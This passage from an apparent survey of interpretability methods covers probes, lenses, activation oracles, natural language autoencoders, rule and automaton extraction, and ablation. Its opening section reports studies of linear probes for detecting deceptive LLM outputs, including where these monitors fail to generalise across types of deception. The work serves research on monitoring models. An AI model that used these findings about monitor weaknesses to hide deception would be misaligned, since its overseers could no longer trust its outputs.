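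*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trained five probes in this way. Three had an AUC of 1.000 on new examples of the same kind, but the best probe reached only 0.722 on two other datasets combined. The best probe scored 0.992 on one of these, AI Liar, where an instruction at the start makes each example honest or deceptive and the model's replies are the same in both cases. On the other, which involves role-play, the deception is in the reply itself, and the best probe scored 0.706.

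The score of 0.992 is weak evidence that the probe can detect lies, because a probe that recognised only the instruction to deceive would also score well. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that instruction pairs capture an intent to deceive rather than any particular kind of deceptive content. The choice of pair explained 70.6% of the variance in their probes' performance. A single general-purpose probe improved AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so 0.108 is an upper limit. Experiments with synthetic data suggest that this limit is reachable if the type of deception is known in advance, but someone monitoring a deployed model often won't know the type.

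### Reading activations as words

A probe for tense can find only tense, and it needs labelled examples. A lens instead uses the words that the model can already produce. After the last layer, a language model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix, W_U, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist published in 2020, applies this step to an earlier layer:

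p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The lens isn't trained, so unlike a probe, it can't learn a task itself. But the formula produces a ranked list of words for any vector, even random noise, so a plausible word at the top of one list is weak evidence.

*U-Space* (2026) describes the logit lens as treating the remaining layers as the identity, as if they passed the vector on unchanged. This works well near the end of a model but badly near the beginning. The tuned lens, from 2023, corrects for the missing layers with a linear map for each layer, trained to make the result match the model's final output. Because of this training, the map can add information that the layer has not yet computed. For example, if a model has to identify a spider before it can give the number of legs, the map may already produce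 "8" at a layer that only represents "spider".

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, report that the tuned lens does tend to "skip ahead" in this way. They introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which the earlier work on neuron outputs also used. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. For each layer, they measured how the residual stream there affects the final layer at the same position and all later ones, and averaged over 1,000 prompts:

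J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing. Suppose the residual stream holds two numbers, the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" in that order. The logit lens decodes an activation of (1, 2) as "Rome". If the remaining layers on average add the second number to the first and halve the second, J_ℓ turns the activation into (3, 1), which decodes as "Paris". The averaging is meant to separate the model's general tendency to say a word from how it uses the concept in one prompt.

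Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at later layers and "seven" at even later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. Without such an instruction, the target words almost never appeared in the lens. This control is useful because the lens always produces some words, so it could have shown these by chance.

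They also changed the activations. When the model had silently chosen a sport and the lens showed "Soccer", replacing the soccer direction with the rugby one made the model answer "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. They then took a fuller representation of each concept, recorded while the model prepared to talk about it, and split it into the part that a few lens directions could express and the rest. Swapping the first part succeeded 59% of the time, although it held only 6–7% of the variation, while swapping the rest succeeded 5% of the time.

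These tests are good evidence that the lens finds what the model is ready to output, but they also show that it does not decode most of the activation. Its formula finds only directions that affect output words, so it may miss information that the model uses in other ways. Barez and colleagues report that in Sonnet 4.5 it works best between roughly 38% and 92% of the model's depth. The lens also reads one token at a time, so "photo" could stand for a photograph or for the start of "photoperiodism". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the method to longer expressions.

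### Asking a language model about activations

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, uses a language model to put an activation into words. A researcher records an activation while the model processes one prompt, then runs the model on a second prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?", and inserts the activation at the question mark. The repeated pattern makes the model likely to output a word for whatever the activation represents. But the model was not trained to process inserted activations, and the insertion can distort the result.

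LatentQA, also from 2024, trains the decoder specifically to answer questions about activations. Each training example contains an activation, a question about it and the correct answer. The researchers know the answer because they control what the first model reads, for instance by telling it to reply with a hint of triumphant pride. Costarelli, Allen and Field (2024) ran an early test of how far such training carries over. In *Meta-Models*, they trained decoders on other tasks and then asked them whether a model was lying. A decoder trained only on the sentiment of film reviews was right 75% of the time. Adding emotions and languages to its training lowered this to about 50%, no better than chance. They ran each combination only twice, so some of the variation may be luck.

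Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether decoders needed the activations at all. In the standard tests, decoders had to supply facts such as a country's currency, given activations from a prompt that mentioned the country. The researchers gave an ordinary copy of the same model the prompt instead of the activations. These are the average accuracies over six kinds of fact.

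| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LatentQA's method | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Reading the activations gave no overall advantage over reading the text, so a decoder could have recovered the country's name from the activations and answered from its own knowledge. Li and colleagues then trained the target model on biographies that the decoder had never seen, describing invented people and details such as their favourite foods and sports. All three methods scored 0.00. Li and colleagues also did the reverse, training the decoder, but not the target, on such biographies. The decoders then answered correctly in 12–50% of cases, depending on the method and the question, even though the target had never learned the facts. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses from a short list of options, but a faithful decoder would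 not have given an answer.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million examples of more varied kinds. Besides questions about instructions, these included yes-or-no questions about texts and a task of predicting the words before or after the recorded activations. The decoder adds each recorded vector v to its own activation h at a placeholder token, after scaling v to the same length as h:

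h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle had learned only from the original model's activations, and the prompts did not contain the word, so a correct answer was unlikely to come from the text or the oracle's own knowledge. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. When models followed a hidden instruction, the oracle identified it 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best such method. On facts about fictional people, oracles for open models were right about 14% of the time, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35%.

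The secret-word result shows that decoders can read something from activations that they could not get elsewhere. But an oracle with 21% accuracy is usually wrong, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often answers even when its confidence is low. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that the public oracles' answers were often too vague to be proved wrong, and that the oracles made up details when asked for specifics. It attributes many of their apparent successes to text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the words near the activation and paraphrases them. Training an oracle to predict nearby words makes this particularly likely.

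Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, found that part of the problem was the scoring. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic (telling a user what they wanted to hear), an oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 because it tended to answer "No" every time. But its scores for "Yes" were usually higher on the sycophantic examples, with an AUC of 0.83. The scores therefore contained information about sycophancy, though that information may have come from nearby text.

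They also changed the training questions to make text inversion less useful. A language model splits another model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second half that should be hard to answer from the text of the first. The oracle has to answer it from activations recorded during the first half. This and other changes raised the score on a new set of tests from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance.

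Repeated sampling can filter out some wrong answers. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only cases in which at least eight of ten answers agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of the cases remained. For narrow questions, a simple linear probe may still be the better tool. Even when Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on a set of narrow tasks, the oracles did not outperform linear probes.

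### Descriptions tested by reconstruction

Question-answering decoders need training examples with known answers, and researchers seldom know what an activation represents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this with two language models. The first, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a text z. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training rewards the pair for reducing

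‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. Both models first learn from summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation, which gives the verbaliser a readable style to start from. The score for reconstruction is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always producing the average activation, and 1 if it is perfect. It rose from 0.3–0.4 after this first stage to 0.6–0.8 by the end of training.

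The reward depends only on recovering the activation, so a description could earn a high reward without being true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to identify an activation, not that it describes the activation correctly. In an extreme case, the verbaliser could write "cooking" for every activation about sport, and the reconstructor would learn to turn "cooking" back into an activation about sport. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly worse. This makes it unlikely that the exact wording carries a code, but the test would not detect consistently wrong descriptions, because translating them preserves their meaning.

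Many of the descriptions contain false statements. For example, a description may name a particular king when the text is only about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that statements repeated at several nearby tokens were more often true. They could check only statements about the text, so nobody knows how often statements about a model's reasoning are false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues changed the training to model the whole range of activations that fit a description instead of a single one. This limited the growth of false statements during training.

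Some descriptions led to findings that the researchers could confirm by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, where they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. They also replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description of a planned rhyme, used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in activations, and applied that change to the model. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

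Measurements in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) also show Šekrst and Geld's distinction. Scores on all the tests improved during the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's historical period or the method behind a mathematical answer, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace information useful to an investigator with information that helps more with reconstruction.

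Bazzani and Mossing also ran a version of the text-only comparison. They asked Qwen3-8B about an author's native language, a blogger's age or a book's period, giving it either the document or descriptions of activations from 4–8 random points in it. The descriptions led to more accurate answers for almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question. This is better evidence than the earlier tests, because the text alone led to worse answers. However, the verbaliser is a retrained copy of Qwen and may have inferred some of these facts from the text it recovered. Claude Opus 4.8 also did much better with the documents alone than Qwen did with the descriptions, so the advantage depends partly on which model answers the questions.

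Neither longer training nor the changes to the method helped determine whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer, which requires knowing what the model would have done without the hint. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about that. They cite a 2026 study by Karvonen and others in which several methods of reading activations, including these autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether changes to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

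## Extracting rules, automata and symbolic structure

Rule extraction tries to find a substitute for the whole network, such as a list of if-then rules, that a person can both read and run. A decoder describes only one activation at a time, and nobody can run its description to check whether it gives the network's answers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) calls rule extraction critical in fields where people must validate a model before using it, such as credit scoring and medical diagnosis.

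Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks*, sorted the early methods by how far they look inside the network. Decompositional methods translate each hidden and output unit into a rule and then join the rules together. Pedagogical methods only query the network. They record its outputs on many inputs and fit rules to the answers. *Understanding the data* lists this difference as a method's "translucency". Andrews and colleagues judged the rules themselves by four criteria:

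- Accuracy is how often the rules classify new examples correctly.
- Fidelity is how often the rules give the same output as the network.
- Consistency is whether rules from separate training runs classify new examples in the same way.
- Comprehensibility is how easily a person can follow the rules, which researchers usually estimate from the number of rules and of conditions in each.

The accuracy and fidelity of extracted rules can differ. If a network gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases right, rules that get all 100 right have 100% accuracy but only 90% fidelity, because they disagree with the network on its 10 mistakes.

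### M-of-N rules

Suppose a unit with a logistic activation function has three on-off inputs, each with a weight of 6, and a bias of −9. Its net input is −9, −3, 3 or 9 when none, one, two or three inputs are on, so its activation is about 0, 0.05, 0.95 or 1. The unit therefore computes "at least two of three", which can be written as a single M-of-N rule (at least M of N conditions are true). Rules that use only "and" would need three lines to express this, one for each pair of inputs, and would need 184,756 lines to express "at least ten of twenty".

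Training seldom produces equal weights, so the extraction method has to make them equal. Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a unit that has seven inputs and activates when their weighted sum exceeds 10.9. The weights from A, C and F are between 6.0 and 6.2, and the other four are between 1.0 and 1.2. The method groups similar weights and replaces each with its group's average, here 6.1 and 1.1. It then removes groups that can't affect the outcome. The small weights are such a group, because one large weight plus all four small ones totals 10.5, which is too little, and two large weights total 12.2, which is enough alone. After retraining the biases to correct for these changes, the method produces the rule "2 of {A, C, F}".

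This only works if every unit is nearly on or nearly off. Each hidden unit also needs a name for the rules to be readable. Towell and Shavlik got names by building the network from rules that experts had already written, with a unit for each intermediate conclusion. They assumed that training did not change what the units meant.

Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, tested the method on DNA. One task was to recognise the 53 promoters, short sequences that start gene expression, in a set of 106 sequences. The rules they took from the biological literature were too strict to recognise any of the promoters, so their accuracy was 50%. They turned these rules into a network, trained it and extracted new rules from it. From a network with about 3,000 connections, the M-of-N method produced nine rules. A rival method, which searched for every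 set of inputs sufficient to turn a unit on, produced an average of 322. On new sequences, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than the rival's, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from the networks'.

On the training examples, the M-of-N rules agreed with the network 99% of the time for promoters and 93% for a second task, finding the points where cells cut out superfluous genetic material. The rival method's rules agreed 87% and 86% of the time. But when the network was wrong, the M-of-N rules agreed with it only 10% of the time on promoters and 31% on the second task, so they are little help in explaining the network's mistakes, which are often what people most want explained. Towell and Shavlik suggest that extraction removes small weights that had fitted accidents of the training data. This would also explain why the rules sometimes classified new examples better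 than the network did.

They also tested the M-of-N method on an artificial problem with a known answer, in which exactly two of six conditions must hold. Ordinary rules need 15 lines of six conditions each to express this. The method recovered the correct rule whenever the network learned the problem, but some networks started from rules so misleading that they never learned it.

### TREPAN

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, removed the need for a specially built network. Their algorithm, TREPAN, is pedagogical, so it works on any classifier it can query. It produces a decision tree in which each internal node tests the input, possibly with an M-of-N condition, and each leaf gives a class.

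An ordinary tree-learning program has few examples left by the time it reaches the lower branches. TREPAN generates new ones that satisfy all the conditions on the path so far and asks the network to label them, so that it considers at least 1,000 examples before choosing each question. It expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity)

where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node. A node that receives 40% of inputs and already agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. One that receives 10% and agrees on half scores 0.05, so TREPAN expands it first.

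Craven and Shavlik compared the trees with those of C4.5, a standard program that learns directly from the training data.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 | Internal nodes, TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 | 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 | 9.2 |
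| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 | 11.2 |

Learning from the network gave better trees than learning from the data, though the difference on promoters was not statistically significant. Fidelity should be compared with the agreement expected from accuracy alone. On a yes-or-no task, two classifiers with accuracies of 90.6% and 87.6% would agree on about 80% of cases even if their errors were independent, so the 85.7% fidelity on promoters is weak evidence that the tree captured anything specific to the network. For heart disease, the same calculation gives 72%, far below the tree's 94.1%. TREPAN also draws each feature's value separately when it generates examples, so some of its queries may combine values that never occur together in real patients or DNA.

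### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network can read a sequence of any length, so researchers usually describe it with a finite automaton instead of a tree, which takes a fixed list of inputs. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each current state and input symbol. It accepts a sequence if it finishes in a state marked as accepting.

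Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks on strings of symbols that either followed or broke the rules of a small grammar. Giles and colleagues could extract a grammar both during and after training, without knowing it beforehand. Extraction of this kind goes as follows:

1. Divide the range of each hidden unit into q equal intervals. With N units, this cuts the space of hidden states into q^N cells.
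2. Start from the network's initial state and feed it each possible symbol. Every new cell that the network enters becomes a state of the automaton, and every move becomes an entry in its table.
3. Repeat from each new cell until no more appear, and mark a state as accepting if the network's output there is "yes".
4. Merge states that no further input could tell apart.
5. Start with a small q and increase it until the automaton classifies the training strings correctly.

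Suppose a network with two hidden units has learned to accept strings with an even number of 1s. With q = 2, each unit's activation is classed as either low or high, which gives four possible cells, and the search might find three of them.

| Cell | Accepting? | After 0 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X (high, low), the start | yes | X | Y |
| Y (low, high) | no | Y | Z |
| Z (high, high) | yes | Z | Y |

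X and Z are both accepting. From either, a 0 leaves the network in the same cell and a 1 takes it to Y. Every continuation gives the same result from both, so they merge, leaving one state for "even so far" and one for "odd so far".

### Kolen's objection

The procedure always produces discrete states because it treats each grid cell as one. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that the resulting automaton may therefore reflect the observer more than the network. Two network states are equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs, and states in the same cell may not. He ran a small recurrent network from 1,000 starting states, all within a ball of radius 0.01. At first they all gave the same output. By the seventh step their outputs had begun to differ, and by the fiftieth the states had spread across the whole region in which the network's states settle. A finer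 grid delays this divergence but doesn't prevent it.

His second example is a dot on a spinning wheel. An observer checks at regular intervals whether the dot is on the right or the left and writes down r or l. Each run of r's is followed by a run of l's of almost the same length. The wheel can spin at any speed, so the runs can be arbitrarily long. No finite automaton can describe all the possible records, because it would have to count the r's without limit. They require a context-free grammar, which is more powerful than a finite automaton. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the records of the same wheels require a context-sensitive grammar, which is more powerful still.

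Kolen shows that a well-fitting automaton does not prove that the network works like one. But researchers can check the automaton's predictions of what the network will do on longer strings. *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* reports that networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, at lengths of up to 1,000. A network whose states drifted apart like those in Kolen's example would be unlikely to do this. Kolen accepts that his objection may not matter to someone who wants only the automaton, not the network.

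### Queries and counterexamples

Later methods relied more on how states behave than on where they lie. Jacobsson, Frank and Federici's *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing* extracted state machines from a language-prediction network without using its weights or layout. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav's *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018) used L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton by making queries. L* assigns two beginnings of a string to the same state only while the network produces the same output for both after every continuation tried so far. In the even-number task, "1" and "111" share a state, but "1" and "11" do not, because the network accepts one and rejects the other. This is Kolen's definition of a state, limited to the continuations that L* has tried.

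To find continuations that L* has missed, Weiss and colleagues also divide up the network's hidden states, coarsely at first. When this division conflicts with the proposed automaton on a string, they run the network on that string. If the automaton is wrong, L* receives the string as a counterexample and revises the automaton. Otherwise the division was too coarse, and they refine it. The division guides the search but no longer defines the automaton's states.

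The search also uncovers errors. One network that recognised simple email addresses had scored 100% on both its training and test sets, yet the search found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. The method can still miss a disagreement, and some tasks have no finite automaton to find. For balanced brackets, it produces a series of larger and larger automata, each of which handles deeper nesting than the one before. (Researchers have since used automaton theory to test whether navigation models have a coherent map.)

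### Programs for transformers

A transformer handles all positions in a text at once, in a fixed number of layers, so a machine that updates one state per symbol is a poor description of it. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021), Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed a programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to a transformer's parts. Calculations at a single position stand for the MLP. An operation called select chooses which positions each position looks at, and aggregate combines what is there, as an attention head does. Reversing a word takes two lines:

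flip = select(indices, length − 1 − indices, ==)

reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)

With "cat", the positions are 0, 1 and 2 and the length is 3. Position 0 gets "t" from position 3 − 1 − 0 = 2, position 1 gets "a" from itself, and position 2 gets "c" from position 0.

Such a program shows that a transformer could do the task this way, but not that a trained one does. (Researchers also compile RASP programs into networks to get test cases whose workings are known.) In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen restricted the transformer before training so that the trained model could be converted into a program. Its residual stream holds separate named variables, each head attends to only one position at a time, and each MLP reads so few variables that a lookup table can replace it. They automatically converted models trained on tasks such as sorting and finding names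 in text into Python programs. Each program matches its model exactly by construction, but one full of large lookup tables can still be hard to understand, and the method doesn't apply to transformers already trained in the ordinary way.

Extraction from ordinary networks has mostly worked when the networks are small. Zhang, Wei and Sun applied L* to transformers in *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024). In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Liao and colleagues converted the hidden states of small recurrent networks into whole numbers and searched for formulas linking them. This produced working programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 had failed to program. The game-playing network that two language models translated into code in 2026 was larger, but Astra had written it by hand.

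### Roles and fillers

A network might also use symbolic structure in its activations without following a program that anyone could write down. If an activation vector were just the sum of the vectors for its words, it could not represent their order, so "house boat" and "boat house" would get the same vector despite their different meanings. In 1987, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution, the tensor product representation. It combines each word, called a filler, with a role, such as "first" or "second", by multiplying every number in the filler's vector by every number in the role's vector.

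Let house = (1, 2), boat = (3, 1), first = (1, 0) and second = (1, 1). Each product is a small table, with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. Adding the tables gives:

house boat = [1 0; 2 0] + [3 3; 1 1] = [4 3; 3 1]

boat house = [3 0; 1 0] + [1 1; 2 2] = [4 1; 3 2]

A semicolon separates the rows. In both cases, the first column is (4, 3), the sum of the two words. The second column is the second word, so it differs between the cases. Subtracting it from the first column gives the first word. For "house boat", (4, 3) − (3, 1) = (1, 2), which is "house".

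In a longer paper in 1990, Smolensky suggested that networks might learn such representations without anyone designing them in. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by fitting the formula

E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

to networks' activations. Here fᵢ and rᵢ are the vectors for each filler and its role, ⊗ is the multiplication just described, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result. The researchers choose the roles, and training finds the vectors, W and b. They then replace the network's own activations with the formula's output and let the network finish the task.

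In ten small networks that reversed lists of letters, the formula led to the right answer at least 99.98% of the time when roles recorded each letter's position from both ends. It did very badly when all letters had the same role. Giving all letters the same role worked well in networks that sorted letters alphabetically, where the original order does not matter. This control shows that the roles have to suit what the network needs to represent.

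McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven language models and studied one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. In every layer, they replaced its vectors for all the parts of the input that varied. With roles designed for each task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original. These roles could be as specific as "second letter in the list that is the value of the variable x", and the researchers' own program assigned them. The result therefore describes the activations, but not how the model works out which role a word has.

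The editing experiments are stronger evidence that the model uses the structure. McCoy and colleagues edited the model's representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists" by subtracting the vectors for "polite" as a description of the object and adding those for "polite" as a description of the subject. The model then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the average success rate was 90.3%. The researchers also left out some pairings of word and role when they fitted the formula. In five of the six tasks, all but arithmetic, the formula predicted the missing pairings far better than it could have if each pairing had its own unrelated vector.

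A separate decoder recovered whole sentences with 71% accuracy from GPT-OSS's activations at the final full stop, and with 96% accuracy from the formula's version of those activations. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model follows the symbolic structure imperfectly and the formula follows it exactly. Another reading is possible, because the formula works from the correct list of words and positions. Its version can therefore encode clearly what the activation contains only faintly, so the 96% doesn't show that the model itself has such a clear record of the sentence.

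### Why rule extraction lost ground

Towell and Shavlik report that even in 1988, a method that allowed at most four conditions per rule produced more than 400 rules for one of a medical network's 23 outputs. The problem grew as networks did, and Mueller and colleagues describe how researchers turned in the 2010s to faster techniques such as saliency maps. Rules also became harder to interpret as inputs changed from features that meant something to a specialist, such as the DNA base at a given position, to the brightness of single pixels, which means almost nothing. Networks with distributed codes also lacked the named hidden units that the M-of-N method depended on.

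Researchers still look for readable mechanisms in networks, and Barez and colleagues liken recent work on circuits in language models to automaton extraction. Researchers also still use the criteria from rule extraction, mostly under other names. They check consistency by testing whether sparse autoencoders find the same features in every run, and they check a form of fidelity by replacing part of a network with a formula or a simulated neuron. But fidelity as originally defined compares only outputs, so one rule can have perfect fidelity to two networks that work differently, such as the two exclusive-or networks from 1986.

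## Removing and swapping parts of the network

The two exclusive-or networks normally give the same outputs, but switching off the hidden unit affects them differently. It changes the hand-built network's output only when both inputs are 1, and the trained network's output only when both are 0.

An intervention changes one part of the network and keeps the input and everything else the same, so any change in the output must come from that part. Recording or probing activations doesn't show whether the output depends on a unit, because a unit with no outgoing connections could have the same activations. Researchers were already removing parts of networks in the late 1980s, and according to Mueller and colleagues, interventions on language models became popular in 2020.

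### Estimating the effect of a removal

Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1989), wanted to trim a trained network to its essential units so that people could describe it with simple rules. They defined a unit's relevance as the error its removal would cause:

ρᵢ = E(without unit i) − E(with unit i)

Computing this directly takes a pass through all the training examples for every unit. They therefore imagined a dial αᵢ that multiplies the unit's output. At 1 the unit works normally, and at 0 it has no effect. One backward pass gives the slope of the error with respect to every dial, and the estimate assumes that the slope stays the same all the way down to zero:

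ρᵢ ≈ −∂E/∂αᵢ, measured at αᵢ = 1

In one test, input A fully determined the answer and inputs B and C were only correlated with it. The network's weights for B and C were still sizeable (1.23 and 0.83, against 3.15 for A). Removing A raised the error by 5.36, while removing any other input had almost no effect. The estimated increase was also by far the largest for A, but at 0.46 it was less than a tenth of the actual increase. A likely reason is that the network's outputs were nearly saturated, which also makes gradient saliency maps misleading.

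Training makes the slope misleading, because training stops where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the error. Mozer and Smolensky saw this in a network where one hidden unit handled a rule covering 15 of 16 cases and another handled the single exception. With the usual squared error, the estimates were 0.029 for the rule and 0.033 for the exception, which wrongly ranked the exception higher. They switched to the plain difference between output and target, which gave 1.49 for the rule and 0.17 for the exception.

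Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), scored individual weights and used the second derivative instead. If the slope is zero at the end of training, the main effect of deleting a weight u comes from the curvature h of the error:

saliency = ½ h u²

A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.5, and a weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.1 has a saliency of 0.2, so the larger weight is safer to delete. In a network that read handwritten digits, the saliencies predicted the damage well until about 800 of the 2,578 adjustable weights had been deleted. After that, the error rose faster than predicted. One reason is that the method adds up the effects of deleting each weight separately, but two weights may do the same job, in which case deleting either is harmless but deleting both is not. Hassibi and Stork (1992) took such pairs into account in *Second order derivatives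 for network pruning* and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removed the wrong weights.

### Lesions in a reading network

In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a network to study deep dyslexia, a reading disorder. People with deep dyslexia may read "river" as "ocean", an error of meaning, and most also make visual errors, such as reading "scandal" as "sandals". *Deep dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) describes the experiment in detail. The network learned to turn the letters of 40 short words into 68 features of meaning, such as "has legs". A group of "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the units for these features and pulled their activations towards the meaning of a known word. Hinton and Shallice then removed units or connections at random, or added noise to the weights, and recorded which word's meaning the output most resembled.

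Damage at almost any point produced both visual errors and errors of meaning more often than chance. "Cat" could become "cot", which looks similar, "dog", which is related in meaning, or "rat", which is both. Visual errors were more common after damage near the letters, and errors of meaning were more common after damage near the meaning units, but neither kind showed where the damage was. A neuropsychologist who saw both kinds in a patient might have looked for two separate injuries.

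Other results show that lesions can easily mislead researchers. Cutting the connections from the clean-up units to the meaning units left the network right on 75% of food words and at most 34% of words in any other category, which suggests that those connections mattered less for food. The effect disappeared in a second network trained from different random weights. Cutting the connections in the other direction left the network right on 40% of words and with no clear answer on the rest. But in 92% of those failures, the meaning units were still closest to the right category (chance would be 20%), so a failure after a lesion doesn't mean that the network has lost the information.

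### What to put in place of a removed part

To ablate a neuron in a language model, researchers replace its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses 0, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over many texts, and resample ablation uses its activation on another text. The choice of value affects the result because 0 may be unusual for the neuron, and later layers process it as they would any other number.

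Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these methods on one scale. They asked language models whether statements were true and paired each statement with a version that had the opposite answer. If v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the original, the dose is

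λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 4 and Δ = −4.

| Intervention on the true statement | New activation | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 |
| Mean ablation, if the average is 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Resample ablation, if the other text gives 3 | 3 | −0.5 |
| Swap with the false partner | 2 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 |

Mean ablation removes the difference between true and false here, but zero ablation pushes the neuron well past its value for a false statement. For a neuron with activations of 1 and −1, zero would be exactly halfway between the two. A zero-ablation study can therefore disturb one neuron much more than another, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the first neuron matters more.

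Changing even one neuron can have a large effect. Ahmad and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of statements and added up its preference for the right answer over the wrong one across each pair. The average total fell from 7.78 to 3.67 when they replaced a single neuron's activation on each statement with its activation on the other statement in the pair.

### Later layers that compensate

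Mozer and Smolensky were surprised that their networks often still met the performance target after losing a hidden unit, even without retraining. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found something similar in language models, where ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. Ablation can therefore make an important part look unimportant.

Some of this compensation occurs because a transformer rescales the residual stream before using it. If an ablation makes the stream smaller, the rescaling enlarges whatever remains, including other evidence for the same answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this on the tokens where each attention head had the largest direct effect on the output, and found that rescaling made up for about 30% of that effect on average. The rest of the compensation was noisy.

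Ahmad and colleagues argue that the other components don't react to the damage. Suppose one component adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later one always subtracts 40% of whatever the first adds, for a total of 6. Ablating the first lowers the total by 6 rather than 10, because the later component, still following the same rule, no longer subtracts 4. That difference of 4 makes the later component appear to compensate for the damage.

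They tested this by setting important neurons to several doses and measuring how much each later component r supported the right answer:

E(λ) = own + γλ

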